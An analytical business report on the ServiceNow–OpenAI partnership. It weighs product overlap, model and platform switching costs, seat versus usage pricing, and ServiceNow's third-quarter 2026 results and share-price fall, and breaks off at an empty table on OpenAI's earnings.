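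Eric Compton, an analyst at the investment research company Morningstar, adds a commercial reason. In *ServiceNow Inc Analysis*, he points out that ServiceNow began in IT departments, which gives it relationships with the teams that approve and install business software. Those teams also decide whether ChatGPT may connect to their company's systems. Compton thinks it makes sense for ServiceNow to expand from IT into employee and customer service, because customers could automate work across the systems they already have and maintain fewer separate workflow tools. He has reservations, though, and the title of a note on ServiceNow's October results includes the words "Still Waiting for AI-Driven Acceleration".

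### Why OpenAI might absorb the work

When Salesforce announced a connection to ChatGPT in December, it called itself "the infrastructure powering every action". The pessimists expect ServiceNow to end up in the same position. Infrastructure can be essential and still earn little, because its users hardly notice who provides it.

They first argue that employees will make requests in the tool they already use most. An employee at the insurance company may use ChatGPT twenty times a day to draft letters and check spreadsheets, but she needs a new laptop only once every few years. If she can request the laptop from ChatGPT, she has little reason to learn where ServiceNow's page is. At its September developer conference, OpenAI described ChatGPT as "a shared surface where humans and agents can collaborate" and invited other companies to launch products inside it (OpenAI's *DevDay 2026 Recap*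 (2026)). ServiceNow would then be one of many services that employees reach through ChatGPT.

ServiceNow would then know less about the people it serves. When the analyst asked ChatGPT for access to the finance database, ServiceNow received only a tool call with four values. Without the conversation, it could not learn that she had tried three other phrases first or that she was also struggling with the audit software, and it could not suggest another ServiceNow product to her. OpenAI's application could make such suggestions, and if two suppliers offered similar tools, OpenAI's model would often choose between them.

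The next step is to rebuild the workflows. Suppose the Leeds office handles parking permits in ServiceNow. An employee fills in her registration number, the office manager approves the request, and the software adds the car to a list. Someone with Codex could probably build this as a small web page in an afternoon, and the office would no longer need ServiceNow for permits. Meeting rooms and visitor badges might follow, and a company that had moved its fifty simplest workflows would look more closely at what it pays for the rest.

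Fears like these have driven down software shares, a fall that traders call the "SaaSpocalypse", after software as a service (SaaS), which customers rent over the internet. In July, *ServiceNow finally might escape the 'SaaSpocalypse' with strong Q2 earnings beat* (Kahn, 2026) suggested that the market might be starting to believe McDermott's account of AI agents. By November, after a late-summer rally, the slump was back. ServiceNow's shares had fallen 27% on 29 October, the day after the OpenAI partnership expanded. CNBC attributed the drop to both the quarterly results and renewed worry about competition from AI.

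This view is hard to attribute to anyone by name. EconoTimes, citing CNBC, refers only to investor concern in general. The investors seem to fear AI companies as a group more than OpenAI in particular. The Information's *ServiceNow Builds an AI Weapon to Target Salesforce Customers* suggests that one cause of the November slump was Anthropic, whose Claude Cowork product had moved beyond programming into legal, finance, human resources and sales work.

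Mitch Ashley, an analyst at the research firm Futurum, has taken a milder position under his own name. In January he described software suppliers as competing to own the layer where trust, policy and execution come together, according to *ServiceNow OpenAI deepen partnership to advance enterprise AI automation*. ServiceNow could win that competition, but he still treats the harness as something other companies also want to sell.

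A fall in ServiceNow's share price is poor evidence that the two companies will become rivals. It shows that investors expect ServiceNow to earn less than they had thought, and slower growth alone would explain that, even if OpenAI never built any workflows.

### Where the products already overlap

The companies already sell products that do some of the same jobs, though few of them match exactly.

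#### The place where employees start

EmployeeWorks is ServiceNow's portal where employees look up information and complete tasks. Gillin (2026) reported in *ServiceNow adds AI agent controls and employee automation tools* that in October ServiceNow added tools that let employees build specialised assistants and automate routine tasks without writing code. ChatGPT Work does much of the same, since it can also answer employees' questions from company information and handle repetitive tasks for them.

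ChatGPT Work and EmployeeWorks overlap, but they suit some different tasks. An employee who wants a presentation for a meeting will go to ChatGPT Work. An employee who wants parental leave needs the company's policy, a request to human resources and a change to their pay, and EmployeeWorks is closer to the systems that handle these. The October integration makes this distinction less clear.

Josh Kahn, a ServiceNow senior vice president, said EmployeeWorks reached $100 million in its first three quarters (Lincoln, 2026, *ServiceNow Targets Back-Office AI Growth as EmployeeWorks Hits $100 Million*). In the third quarter, it had ten deals worth more than $1 million each, and its number of customers grew by 60%. Lincoln doesn't say whether the $100 million is revenue or the yearly value of contracts. Either way, it is less than 1% of the subscription revenue ServiceNow reported for 2025.

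OpenAI's advantage is that many employees have already learned to use ChatGPT at home, while few use an employee portal outside work. Uber's staff now have ChatGPT Work, which OpenAI calls Uber's first company-wide agentic platform for office work. An employer that already has such a product may question whether the same staff need a second one.

#### The tools that build workflows

In early October ServiceNow announced AI Workflow Factory, which is supposed to make workflow improvement continuous. ServiceNow Japan's *ServiceNow、AI Workflow Factoryを発表* (2026) describes three parts. Process Mining examines how work actually moves through the company and finds the processes worth changing. Two AI tools for developers, Autonomous Engineer and Build Agent, then help create the new workflow and check its quality. App Engine runs the finished workflow.

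In ServiceNow's example, a company wants software to resolve 20% more of its enquiries without a person's help. In the past, the company would have put together a specialist team and tried the idea in one business unit at a time. With AI Workflow Factory, Process Mining shows which enquiries software could already handle, the factory builds the workflow, and agents introduce it in several units at once. The software keeps adjusting the process towards the target, while people set the direction and approve the results.

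ServiceNow says companies can build new workflows this way in days instead of months, but it gives no customer results to support the claim. AI Workflow Factory went on sale worldwide on the day of the announcement. Autonomous Engineer, which is meant to plan, build and test software without supervision, was open only to customers who asked for early access.

Codex also plans, writes and tests software. The main difference is where the software can run. ServiceNow designed its builders to produce workflows for its own platform, so every successful project gives a customer another reason to stay. Codex can write a program that runs on ServiceNow, on another supplier's system or on the customer's own server.

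The two can also work together. ServiceNow lets developers use other companies' AI tools alongside its own and run the results on its platform, with a single audit log. A programmer could therefore write the parking permit workflow with Codex and run it in ServiceNow. Whether she bothers would depend on how much data the workflow needs from the rest of the company. A list of cars in one office needs almost none, but a permit that should expire when an employee leaves requires the departure date, which ServiceNow may already have.

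#### Agents with standing duties

The third area is newer. Josh Kahn said ServiceNow is building "autonomous workers", its counterpart to OpenAI's dots, to resolve service desk requests and handle finance tasks. One might chase unpaid invoices too small to be worth a person's time. Others might look for duplicate invoices and fraud, or process bills quickly enough to get early-payment discounts.

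A dot with access to the same accounts could presumably try all of these. ServiceNow's advantage is with its existing customers. Josh Kahn said that, for now, the companies adopting some of the finance features are mainly those that already use related ServiceNow products. This fits the idea that agents work best in the system that holds the records they need. It also means that ServiceNow has yet to show that such agents can win over many companies that keep their records elsewhere.

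### How OpenAI is getting into large companies

The research firm Forrester describes OpenAI's approach to business customers as "push-pull-partner". In Forrester's *IBM Validates OpenAI’s Push-Pull-Partner Enterprise Strategy*, the push is Sam Altman promoting AI to company boards and the public, and OpenAI trying to get ChatGPT users to do more with it, including at work. The pull comes from employees who like ChatGPT at home and bring it to the office, until their employer considers buying it for the company.

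Forrester says this worked very well at first, but Anthropic then did better with Claude Code and Cowork, and OpenAI has been trying to catch up, partly through partners. OpenAI is building its own teams to install its technology for customers, but Forrester thinks it still needs other companies to reach enough of them.

The analysis is about IBM and doesn't mention ServiceNow, but the two companies' agreements with OpenAI are similar. IBM is putting OpenAI's tools into the software that 130,000 of its consultants use, much as ServiceNow is giving ChatGPT Work and Codex to its own staff. IBM also promised to sell OpenAI's products alongside its own services, train its salespeople and meet a sales target. OpenAI gets access to customers who already trust IBM, and a large organisation to test its products.

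Forrester is unenthusiastic about some of OpenAI's other partnerships. Four of the ten consulting firms that Forrester rated best in early 2026 could call themselves launch partners of OpenAI, a title Forrester found vague and "a bit of a mystery". ServiceNow's phrase for OpenAI, "a preferred intelligence capability", isn't much clearer. To test the IBM deal, Forrester suggests that customers ask IBM for an improvement to an OpenAI product and see whether it soon appears in OpenAI's plans. ServiceNow's customers could try the same test.

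Forrester's account partly supports both readings. The partnerships suggest that OpenAI can't yet reach large companies well enough alone, which supports seeing the two companies as partners. But push and pull both strengthen the habit of starting in ChatGPT, and that habit would remain if OpenAI came to need its partners less.

OpenAI's hiring is just as ambiguous. In the spring of 2026 it hired Colin Fleming to lead its marketing to businesses. Fleming had been ServiceNow's chief marketing officer for two years, after thirteen years at Salesforce. *OpenAI 5 Huge Hires From Google, Meta, OpenClaw And ServiceNow In 2026* (Haranas, 2026) also lists the head of Google Cloud's partner programmes and Denise Dresser, the former chief executive of Slack, who became OpenAI's chief revenue officer.

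Fleming knows how ServiceNow presents itself to the executives who buy it, which would be useful for selling either against ServiceNow or alongside it. When he joined, he wrote that with OpenAI's technology ideas need not "sit around waiting for permission, budget, head count or a six-month road map". He was probably thinking of new products and campaigns, and a marketing slogan is weak evidence of a plan to do away with approvals, which ServiceNow earns much of its money by managing.

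The rest of Haranas's list suggests that OpenAI is not about to become a rival to ServiceNow. The two technical recruits, Ruoming Pang and Peter Steinberger, joined to work on AI models and on personal agents, whereas a company preparing to replace the CMDB would want people who had spent years on asset records and change approvals. Haranas also writes that OpenAI is building its business strategy partly around agents that "sit on top of systems", which would leave ServiceNow's system in place beneath OpenAI's agents.

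### How each side answers the other

ServiceNow's first answer to the pessimists is that it doesn't much matter where an employee starts, because with Action Fabric the action runs through ServiceNow either way. The company doesn't seem to rely entirely on this answer, since it is also putting so much effort into EmployeeWorks.

There is early evidence that work hasn't moved away from ServiceNow. The company counted 80 billion workflows a year in January and more than 100 billion by October. Pessimists could reply that they would expect this in the early stages. Even if ServiceNow became just a database behind ChatGPT, it might be busier than ever, since agents can send far more requests than people can type.

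ServiceNow's defenders can accept that some workflows, such as parking permits, can be rebuilt. Their concern would be what happens after forty employees have each built a small tool with Codex. One employee might leave without anyone else knowing how her tool works, and another tool might store home addresses in a file that the whole office can open. This is the chaos McDermott talks about, and it grows as software becomes cheaper to build. ServiceNow's Josh Kahn acknowledged to investors that small rivals can now produce a lot of software with few engineers, and said that ServiceNow tries to stand apart through its governance, workflows and data.

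The pessimists have a good reply to this, based partly on ServiceNow's own marketing. If AI can build a workflow in days, as ServiceNow says of AI Workflow Factory, then the difficulty of building workflows no longer protects ServiceNow. In July McDermott promised smaller companies a conversational service desk with "no tickets" and automation written by AI. He expected many of them to replace their older software, according to Kovar (2026), in *ServiceNow To Target ‘Fortune 500,000’ Customers With New AI-Native Play*. A firm that sells ServiceNow's products told Kovar that ServiceNow might itself be worried about startups that had built their service desks around AI from the start. McDermott's pitch depends on customers finding it easy to switch suppliers, and if it is easy, ServiceNow could also lose its existing customers, who include most of the largest companies in America.

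The reply is weaker for those large companies than for small ones. A firm with 200 employees may have a dozen rules to move, while the insurance company has thousands, many of them connected to payroll, purchasing and security. Agents can copy a rule, but people must first spend time finding it and confirming that it is still right. A mistake could cut off the wrong person's access or pay the wrong invoice.

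OpenAI has given no public sign that it wants ServiceNow's whole business. It earns money when ServiceNow's customers use its models, and competing openly with ServiceNow would put those sales at risk, especially since Anthropic would gladly take them. That could change if OpenAI became the usual starting point for office work, because it might then decide that it no longer needed ServiceNow as a partner.

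### The four points in dispute

Whether the companies remain partners or become rivals depends first on how easily each can be replaced. Those who expect a partnership assume that ServiceNow's records and rules are hard to move, while those who expect OpenAI to displace ServiceNow assume that agents will make moving them easy. OpenAI's replaceability also matters, because if ServiceNow can quickly switch to another company's model, OpenAI has little power to displace it.

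They also disagree about how agents would affect ServiceNow's revenue. ServiceNow could keep every workflow it has today and still earn less if customers paid OpenAI for the agent and paid ServiceNow only a small fee for each record the agent changed. Or agents might run so many workflows that ServiceNow earned more than it ever did from employees filling in forms.

It is harder to say which company would benefit from more reliable agents. Agents that often make mistakes need approvals and fixed steps around them, which is good for ServiceNow, but companies would buy fewer of them. Very reliable agents would sell well, and some companies might then drop the checks. McDermott and Mastantuono would say that a capable agent needs a harness even if it rarely goes wrong, since one bad action could be very expensive.

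The last point is who sets an agent's limits, who can stop it and who is responsible for any damage it causes. ServiceNow wants to set the limits for every agent a company uses, including OpenAI's, and to be able to stop them. If the insurance company's auditors came to accept ChatGPT's built-in controls instead, ServiceNow would lose its best argument for staying between OpenAI and the customer.

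## How easily each partner can be replaced

The insurance company could change the AI model that ServiceNow's products use, change the application in which its employees make requests, or move its records and workflows out of ServiceNow. OpenAI would lose business from either of the first two changes, and ServiceNow would lose business from the third. Some of these changes would be much harder than others.

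### Changing the model

ServiceNow announced an agreement with Anthropic on 28 January 2026, eight days after its agreement with OpenAI. According to Anthropic's *ServiceNow chooses Claude to power customer apps and increase internal productivity* (2026), Claude became "a preferred model" across ServiceNow's platform, close to the phrase ServiceNow had just used for OpenAI. Claude is also the default in Build Agent, ServiceNow's tool for turning written descriptions into applications and workflows. Being the default is probably worth more than being preferred, because programmers who don't choose a model will use Claude.

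Amit Zavery explained the choice of Claude in Axios' *Anthropic will power ServiceNow agents, deepen Claude integration* (2026). He called its coding ability "definitely the market leading" and said Anthropic had been willing to solve problems jointly with ServiceNow. Customers can still choose other models for their workflows, and Zavery named Google, OpenAI and Anthropic as companies that want to work with ServiceNow.

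The trade publication Reworked described ServiceNow as hedging across model providers, but also wrote that the January agreement made OpenAI's model the only one natively embedded in the platform. That seems to conflict with Claude's position in Build Agent, unless "natively embedded" has some narrow technical meaning.

For a customer, the main work in changing models is testing the new one. If the insurance company uses an OpenAI model to sort incoming incidents, it could run a few hundred old incidents through Claude and compare the results with what its technicians did. It might have to reword some instructions. The incidents, the approval rules and the employees' accounts would stay where they were.

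The change may be more expensive for ServiceNow itself. If it guaranteed OpenAI a minimum payment, it might still owe the money after its customers had moved to Claude. ServiceNow is also developing real-time voice agents with OpenAI. Anthropic's announcement covers coding, faster installation and products for particular industries, but not voice, so Claude is not an obvious replacement there.

Agents are also harder to replace than models. The AI Economy's *Claude Code Becomes the Engine Behind ServiceNow’s Vibe Coding Agent* (2026) reported that Build Agent used to run on the general Claude model and now runs by default on Claude Code, Anthropic's coding assistant. Each coding agent has its own way of opening files, running tests and asking for permission, so ServiceNow would have to adapt its product to switch to another. The OpenAI agents that ServiceNow agreed to add in October could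 make OpenAI harder to replace for the same reason.

ServiceNow has at least one option that depends on neither OpenAI nor Anthropic. At its conference in May 2026, it expanded a collaboration with the chipmaker NVIDIA to build specialised agents on open models, which other companies can download and run. These models may be less capable than the best from OpenAI or Anthropic, but many service desk jobs, such as telling a broken screen from a forgotten password, are simple enough not to need the best model.

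### Changing where employees ask

Anthropic offers a connector that lets people use ServiceNow from Claude. Anthropic says users can run workflows for IT, human resources, customer service, security and risk with their existing ServiceNow permissions.

Claude therefore competes directly with ChatGPT as the place where employees make requests. Both applications support the Model Context Protocol, so the administrator could offer Claude the same three tools that ChatGPT used for the analyst's database request, and the request would go to the same manager.

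Anthropic was also the first design partner for Action Fabric, which ServiceNow launched almost six months before OpenAI announced its own integration. In ServiceNow's example, a product manager has changed jobs within her company and keeps finding things she can't open. Claude checks her access through ServiceNow, which finds five missing items. She drops one that she doesn't need, and ServiceNow sends the other four requests for approval. The example doesn't require Claude in particular, and ServiceNow named Microsoft's Copilot and customers' own agents as alternatives.

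Constellation Research's *ServiceNow Knowledge 2026* calls this "headless" operation, meaning people can use the platform without opening its own screens, and notes that Salesforce had already done the same. The firm expects business software companies to have little choice, because their customers could build agents in either Claude or ChatGPT.

ServiceNow's own staff use both Anthropic's and OpenAI's tools. In January it was giving Claude and Claude Code to its more than 29,000 employees (the 20,500 in its company profile is an older figure), and nine months later it promised everyone ChatGPT Work and Codex. Claude Code and Codex do much the same job. ServiceNow may be comparing them or letting each team choose.

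The same rollout shows why an application can be difficult to remove. ServiceNow's salespeople use a coaching tool that connects Claude to company data and web search to prepare for meetings. In early tests it cut preparation time by up to 95%. To replace Claude, ServiceNow would have to rebuild those connections, check that the new briefings were as good, buy licences and persuade salespeople to change their habits.

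A single request leaves little behind in ChatGPT, so the analyst could send her next one from Claude without losing much. Replacing an agent that has worked for months could lose more. An OpenAI dot that had followed a supplier contract since the spring might have a record of which promises the supplier had broken and which manager wanted to hear about them. Its replacement would have to start again unless the company could export that history in a form another agent could use. So far, dots are most prominent in OpenAI's agreement with Salesforce.

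### OpenAI's agreements with Salesforce

In October 2025, the sales software company Salesforce (2025) announced that it would combine OpenAI's models with its workflows in ChatGPT and in Slack, its messaging service. It also planned to let merchants sell goods to ChatGPT users. The Decoder reported that Salesforce was expanding its work with Anthropic at the same time, adding Claude to Slack and to Agentforce, its platform for AI agents, with regulated industries in mind.

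An early result was a sales app inside ChatGPT. A salesperson could type that a deal was won, and the app would update the record. It could also write an account plan and save it to Salesforce.

The agreement of 2 December 2026, which the companies call ChatGPTforce, goes further by giving ChatGPT a new plugin with a connection to Salesforce and about 60 "skills" for particular jobs. According to OpenAI's *Salesforce* page, these jobs include planning a campaign and drafting a quote, and the plugin can read and write data. EconoTimes' *OpenAI and Salesforce Expand Partnership With ChatGPT Workflows* (2026) calls the integration a beta. Gadgets Magazine's *SALESFORCE AND OPENAI LAUNCH CHATGPTFORCE TO BRING CRM INTO CHATGPT* (2026) reports that the plugin is already available and that voice features in Slackbot, Slack's assistant, will follow in early 2027.

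The December terms are more specific than those ServiceNow got five weeks earlier.

| | ServiceNow, 28 October 2026 | Salesforce, 2 December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Data access | Business context from ServiceNow, through a new integration | Live sales, marketing and pricing data, through Salesforce's MCP server |
| Permissions | Under ServiceNow's general rules, the employee's own permissions, plus an administrator's approval of each workflow | The employee's existing Salesforce permissions and approvals |
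| Dots | OpenAI's summary names only ChatGPT and Codex | Dots can work around the clock on Salesforce data, in ChatGPT or Slack |
| Availability | Promised for the future | Plugin available at launch, depending on the customer's plan and settings |

The permissions are much the same, since both companies let ChatGPT do only what the employee could do herself. Dots are the clearest difference. In an example from Salesforce, a dot prepares a briefing for a customer meeting and keeps it up to date. If the customer's support problem becomes critical the day before the meeting, the dot adds it to the briefing and alerts the salesperson in Slack. It asks her when something needs a decision or approval.

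A dot could do something similar with ServiceNow, such as watching for purchase requests that have sat with a manager for a week. ServiceNow plans to build its own autonomous workers, which might make it less eager to promote OpenAI's, though Salesforce accepted dots even though it sells its own agents. Salesforce had also been working on its ChatGPT connection for more than a year, which explains the gap in availability.

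Salesforce can also help OpenAI target its advertising better, because marketers can use Salesforce's software to tell OpenAI which purchases followed an advertisement in ChatGPT. ServiceNow has little comparable data, since records such as reports of broken laptops are of no use to advertisers. OpenAI is also a Salesforce customer and uses its software and Slack across the business.

OpenAI could still replace Salesforce, because it doesn't depend on one software company to make ChatGPT useful at work. Two weeks before ChatGPTforce, OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT for Sales* announced the company's own plugin for salespeople and more than 30 new and expanded plugins from partners.

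OpenAI may still depend on ServiceNow at a particular customer. The insurance company keeps its equipment records and access rules in ServiceNow, so OpenAI's agreement with Salesforce can't help the analyst get into the finance database. OpenAI could keep growing without ServiceNow as a partner, but ChatGPT would become less useful at thousands of large companies.

### Moving the records and workflows

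A large company that wants to leave ServiceNow has few alternatives. Charles Betz, an analyst at Forrester, recalled in 2026 that two years earlier his firm had seen the IT management market consolidating around two broad platforms, ServiceNow and Atlassian (which makes the Jira project-tracking software). Many suppliers sell good products for one part of the work, but a customer who chose several would have to connect them.

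The insurance company's workflow for a new employee, for example, runs through several departments. ServiceNow's software times each step and raises an alarm if one stalls. To move this workflow, the company would have to reconnect every department's systems and test cases such as someone starting in the middle of a month. It would probably run the old and new systems side by side for a while, and it would need to keep the old approvals where auditors could find them.

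AI may make switching cheaper. ServiceNow is using Claude to try to halve the time customers take to start using its products, a target it hasn't yet shown it can meet. Atlassian could use the same kind of model to help customers leave ServiceNow, though it would save them more on writing the new workflows than on the weeks of running two systems at once.

The insurance company could also reduce its dependence on ServiceNow without moving anything. Salesforce sells MuleSoft MCP Bridge, which turns a company's existing programming interfaces into tools that ChatGPT and other agents can use. With a product like this, ChatGPT could call the payroll and badge systems directly. The company would still need to make sure nobody got a badge before security approved it. If it wrote fixed rules for that, it would have built a workflow outside ServiceNow.

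ServiceNow seems more likely to miss out on its customers' new workflows than to lose many customers at once. A company could leave its old workflows on ServiceNow for ten years and build most of its new ones elsewhere. ServiceNow would keep the customer, but its share of the customer's work would shrink.

### What the open agreements mean for the balance of power

The partnership isn't exclusive on either side, so OpenAI has limited power over ServiceNow as a model supplier. If OpenAI raised its prices sharply, ServiceNow could recommend Claude instead, which many of its customers could start using after some testing. A guaranteed minimum payment to OpenAI would weaken the threat of switching until the contract ended, but wouldn't remove it.

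The agreements give ServiceNow less protection against losing its place on employees' screens. If the analyst switches from ChatGPT to Claude, she still isn't opening ServiceNow's portal. Competition among several AI companies for her requests makes it harder for any one of them to dictate terms to ServiceNow, but all of them could learn more about what she wants than ServiceNow does.

ServiceNow still expects to gain from the spread of outside agents. It cites a forecast by the research firm IDC that there will be more than 2.2 billion active AI agents worldwide by 2030, up from about 28.6 million in 2025. The forecast covers agents of every kind, many of which will never need a ServiceNow record. Even so, a platform that worked only with ChatGPT could not serve agents made by other companies.

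ServiceNow controls the records, so it could in theory refuse to let ChatGPT connect to them. That would be hard in practice because the insurance company pays for both products and would be angry if they stopped working together. Some employees would also go back to copying text between windows.

The open agreements make it less likely that OpenAI alone could take over ServiceNow's work, but they also weaken the case that these two companies need each other in particular. ServiceNow can get good models from several suppliers, and OpenAI has many other partners that can provide some of the business records it needs. The insurance company is the least free of the three to switch, because its own records and rules are the hardest to move.

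## Who earns money when agents do the work

The insurance company could keep its records and rules in ServiceNow for years and still pay less for the software. Business software suppliers have traditionally charged per user, and fewer people may need the software once agents do the work.

### Charging for people and charging for work

A seat licence is a fee for each person who can use a piece of software. Service desk suppliers usually charge for the technicians who handle requests and let other employees submit them at no extra cost. The seats most at risk are therefore those of the technicians in Leeds, not that of the analyst who wants access to the finance database. With seat licences, the insurance company knows its bill in advance, and ServiceNow receives the same amount in quiet and busy months.

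Under usage pricing, the customer pays for each action, call or unit of computing. This suits agents better, because one agent may do the work of fifty people in March and almost nothing in April. But the bill is harder to predict, because an agent that repeats a failed search all night could run up charges before anyone notices.

ServiceNow charges in both ways. It measures use of its AI functions in units called assists, and it sells Flow, its new conversational service desk, by usage. Some of its prices depend on neither people nor actions. In April, Fortune (2026) quoted the company's list of what it charges for besides seats, including "tokens and assets and infrastructure, hardware and connectors". An insurer that doubles its servers might therefore pay more even if the same ten people look after them.

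ServiceNow can also earn money from requests made in outside applications. Bill McDermott, its chief executive, told investors on 28 October that the new ChatGPT plugin for ServiceNow runs on Action Fabric, according to the Chinese transcript in 金融界's *ServiceNow(NOW.US)Q3电话会* (2026). ServiceNow should therefore be able to charge for requests that start in ChatGPT, which weakens the argument that it loses its income once employees stop opening its portal.

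McDermott also said that customers' use of assists through Action Fabric had grown 500% in one quarter. ServiceNow launched Action Fabric in May, so the earlier quarter included at most two months of use, and the starting figure was probably small.

### An illustrative calculation

Suppose the insurance company pays $100 a month for each of 1,000 ServiceNow seats, or $1.2 million a year. Agents then take over enough of the work for the company to cancel half the seats, and ServiceNow loses $600,000 a year. If ServiceNow charges five cents for each action an agent takes, it needs 12 million actions a year to make up the loss. Both prices are invented to keep the arithmetic simple.

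That is 24,000 actions for each cancelled seat, or about 96 per working day. An agent replacing a technician who handled 15 incidents a day would have to take six or seven paid actions on each one. That number isn't absurd, since the agent might read the incident, look up the laptop, search for similar faults, update the record, order a part and tell the employee. But the result depends heavily on the price and the amount of work.

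| Illustrative case | Income from seats | Income from actions | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 seats, no agents | $1,200,000 | $0 | $1,200,000 |
| 500 seats, 12 million actions at 5 cents | $600,000 | $600,000 | $1,200,000 |
| 500 seats, 12 million actions at 3 cents | $600,000 | $360,000 | $960,000 |
| 500 seats at $125, 9 million actions at 5 cents | $750,000 | $450,000 | $1,200,000 |
| 500 seats, 30 million actions at 5 cents | $600,000 | $1,500,000 | $2,100,000 |

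The same income can produce different profits because an extra person using a web page costs ServiceNow very little, while each action by an agent may need a language model. If the model costs one cent an action, 12 million actions cost $120,000. At three cents, they cost $360,000, which leaves ServiceNow $240,000 of the $600,000 it charged.

A rough calculation suggests that ServiceNow's subscription revenue per workflow is holding steady as the volume of work grows. Its 2025 subscription revenue came to about 16 cents for each of the 80 billion workflows it counted in January. The nearly $15.8 billion it expects for 2026 also comes to about 16 cents for each of the more than 100 billion workflows it counted in October. Most of these workflows probably involve no AI agent, so the average could hide a fall in what ServiceNow earns from the ones that do.

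### ServiceNow's third quarter

ServiceNow published its results for July to September on the day the partnership expanded. Revenue was $4.106 billion, 20.5% more than a year earlier. Subscription revenue grew 21% to $3.988 billion, compared with the 24.5% growth ServiceNow (2026) reported for the previous quarter. Customers renewed 98% of the contracts that came due.

ServiceNow's net income fell by about 45%, from $502 million to $277 million. 金融界's *ServiceNow(NOW.US)Q3净利润同比下滑近45%至2.77亿美元 股价盘后跌超18%* (2026) lists the costs that rose most. Each quarter, ServiceNow writes off part of what it paid for other companies, including the security firm Armis, and that charge rose from $33 million to $198 million. Stock-based pay rose from $492 million to $633 million, and severance from $24 million to $87 million. Without these and similar items, profit rose by 5% to $1.039 billion. The fall in net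 income is therefore poor evidence that agents are taking ServiceNow's business.

#### What the $1.7 billion target counts

ServiceNow raised its 2026 target for AI contracts to $1.7 billion, up from $1 billion at the start of the year and $1.5 billion in May.

The target is for annual contract value (ACV), the yearly value of the AI contracts customers have signed. A three-year contract for $3 million adds $1 million. A contract signed on 30 December adds its full yearly value, even though ServiceNow earns almost nothing from it that year. ServiceNow's $100 million figure for EmployeeWorks is also ACV.

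24/7 Wall St. describes the $1.7 billion as "net new", which would exclude contracts signed before 2026. But McDermott presented it as a level to reach by year-end, so it is more likely the total. It would equal about 11% of ServiceNow's expected 2026 subscription revenue, although contract value and revenue don't match exactly.

ServiceNow's AI contracts can increase while customers keep paying by the seat rather than by usage. Richmond (2026) reported in *Live* that customers who upgrade to ServiceNow's AI packages pay 20% to 30% more. If the insurance company pays $125 for each seat instead of $100, ServiceNow's AI sales may rise even though the company pays nothing per action. The size of that rise depends on how much of the package price ServiceNow assigns to AI features.

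ServiceNow said that customers' use of agents in live systems had grown more than 13-fold in a year. The figure doesn't measure how much customers paid or how many seats they gave up.

#### Why contract growth is slowing

Investors also watch current remaining performance obligations (cRPO), the contracted revenue that ServiceNow expects to record in the next twelve months. At the end of September, cRPO was $13.65 billion, up 20.5%, or 21% excluding the effect of exchange rates. ServiceNow forecast growth of 18.5% for the end of December. In January, the company had forecast growth of almost 23% for the first quarter, according to Bloomberg's *ServiceNow Strong Results Overshadowed by AI Disruption Fear* (2026).

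Gina Mastantuono, the chief financial officer, said one reason was that some customers had renewed in the third quarter instead of the fourth. EconoTimes' *ServiceNow Shares Fall 26.95% as Hagens Berman Probes cRPO Disclosures* (2026) quotes her as saying this would have "a negative impact in Q4".

How much this explains depends on when the new contracts start. Suppose the insurance company's $1.2 million contract ends on 31 December. At the end of September, ServiceNow can count the full $1.2 million if the company has already renewed, but only the last three months, or $300,000, if it waits until December. By the end of December, the figure is $1.2 million either way. An early renewal would reduce the December figure only if the new contract also started early. If it ran for one year from 1 October, only nine months, or $900,000, would be left to count then.

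Some of ServiceNow's contracts work like this. The company said in its quarterly filing that US federal agencies sign more 12-month agreements in the third quarter because of their budget cycle, which can make cRPO more variable later. But that cycle is the same every year, so it can't explain a slowdown unless agencies signed more of these agreements than usual.

Mastantuono gave another reason, according to *ServiceNow Tumbles 19% as Slower Contract Growth Overshadows Raised AI Target* (Moadel, 2026). Large AI deals come with extra help to get the software running, and ServiceNow temporarily records the money for that help as professional services. This will take about half a percentage point, or roughly $17 million, off subscription growth in the fourth quarter. The sum is small for ServiceNow, but it shows that some customers still need a lot of human help before their agents can work.

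Usage pricing could also slow cRPO growth while revenue keeps rising. ServiceNow can count the insurance company's actions in advance if the company commits to buying $600,000 worth over the next year, but not if it pays each month for what it used. ServiceNow expects subscription revenue to grow slightly faster in the fourth quarter than in the third, at 21.5% excluding exchange-rate effects. This is consistent with a move towards usage pricing, but also with a change in the timing of renewals.

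### The fall in ServiceNow's share price

ServiceNow's shares fell 27% on 29 October, from $150.13 to $109.67, cutting the company's value by roughly $42 billion. By 17 November the loss had reached 38%, or about $59 billion, according to *ServiceNow Has Lost About $59 Billion in Value in 14 Trading Days* (Phillips, 2026).

Richmond put the share price before the results at about 99 times the company's yearly earnings per share. Investors pay that much only if they expect profits to grow quickly for many years, so even a small sign of slower growth can make them value the company at much less. That could explain why the drop seems large compared with the change in the forecast. The difference between 21% and 18.5% growth is about $300 million of contracted revenue.

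BFM Bourse's *ServiceNow se fait étriller suite à ses prévisions* linked the fall to the forecasts, since most of the results had beaten expectations. Moadel also blamed the cRPO forecast and said analysts doubted whether AI deals would turn into subscriptions.

Acquisitions also played a part. Adjusted earnings were $1.00 a share, two cents less than analysts expected. 钛媒体's *ServiceNow绩后重挫超24%，拖累美股AI应用软件股下跌* attributes the shortfall to lower interest income and the cost of debt after ServiceNow bought Armis. Write-offs for Armis and other purchases didn't contribute, because adjusted earnings exclude them.

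On 4 December the law firm Hagens Berman said it was investigating whether ServiceNow had misled investors about cRPO. The firm was looking for shareholders with large losses, and its announcement doesn't establish that ServiceNow did anything wrong.

#### Why the timing doesn't implicate the partnership

ServiceNow announced its results, its weaker forecast and the expanded partnership on the same day. The share price the next morning reflected all three, along with everything else investors had learned overnight, so nobody can tell from the price alone how much each contributed.

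ServiceNow's shares were already down nearly 4% during trading on 28 October, before the results came out. Other companies' shares also fell on the 29th. Salesforce was down 6% in the morning, and Workday, which sells human resources and finance software, was down 5%. 24/7 Wall St.'s *ServiceNow (NOW) Leads the Session's Decliners With a 26.53% Drop* (2026) lists losses of about 21% at the security company Fortinet and 13% at both Google's parent company and the chipmaker Marvell. The agreement between ServiceNow and OpenAI is unlikely to have caused Marvell's fall.

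Investors were also worried long before October. In January, ServiceNow forecast higher sales than analysts expected, but Bloomberg reported that the forecast failed to calm fears about AI.

However, news about OpenAI can move ServiceNow's share price. In July the shares fell 6.5% in one day after a report that OpenAI planned a new product for large companies, according to Fortune (2026). Investors were reacting to OpenAI as a possible competitor. Some may have seen the October partnership as another step towards competition, while others may have welcomed it. The forecast still better explains most of the later fall, because it changed what investors could expect ServiceNow to earn in the next few months.

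### What OpenAI earns

OpenAI can earn money from the insurance company directly, through ChatGPT, or indirectly, through ServiceNow.

| Where the request starts | What the insurance company pays for | What OpenAI receives |
|---|---|---|
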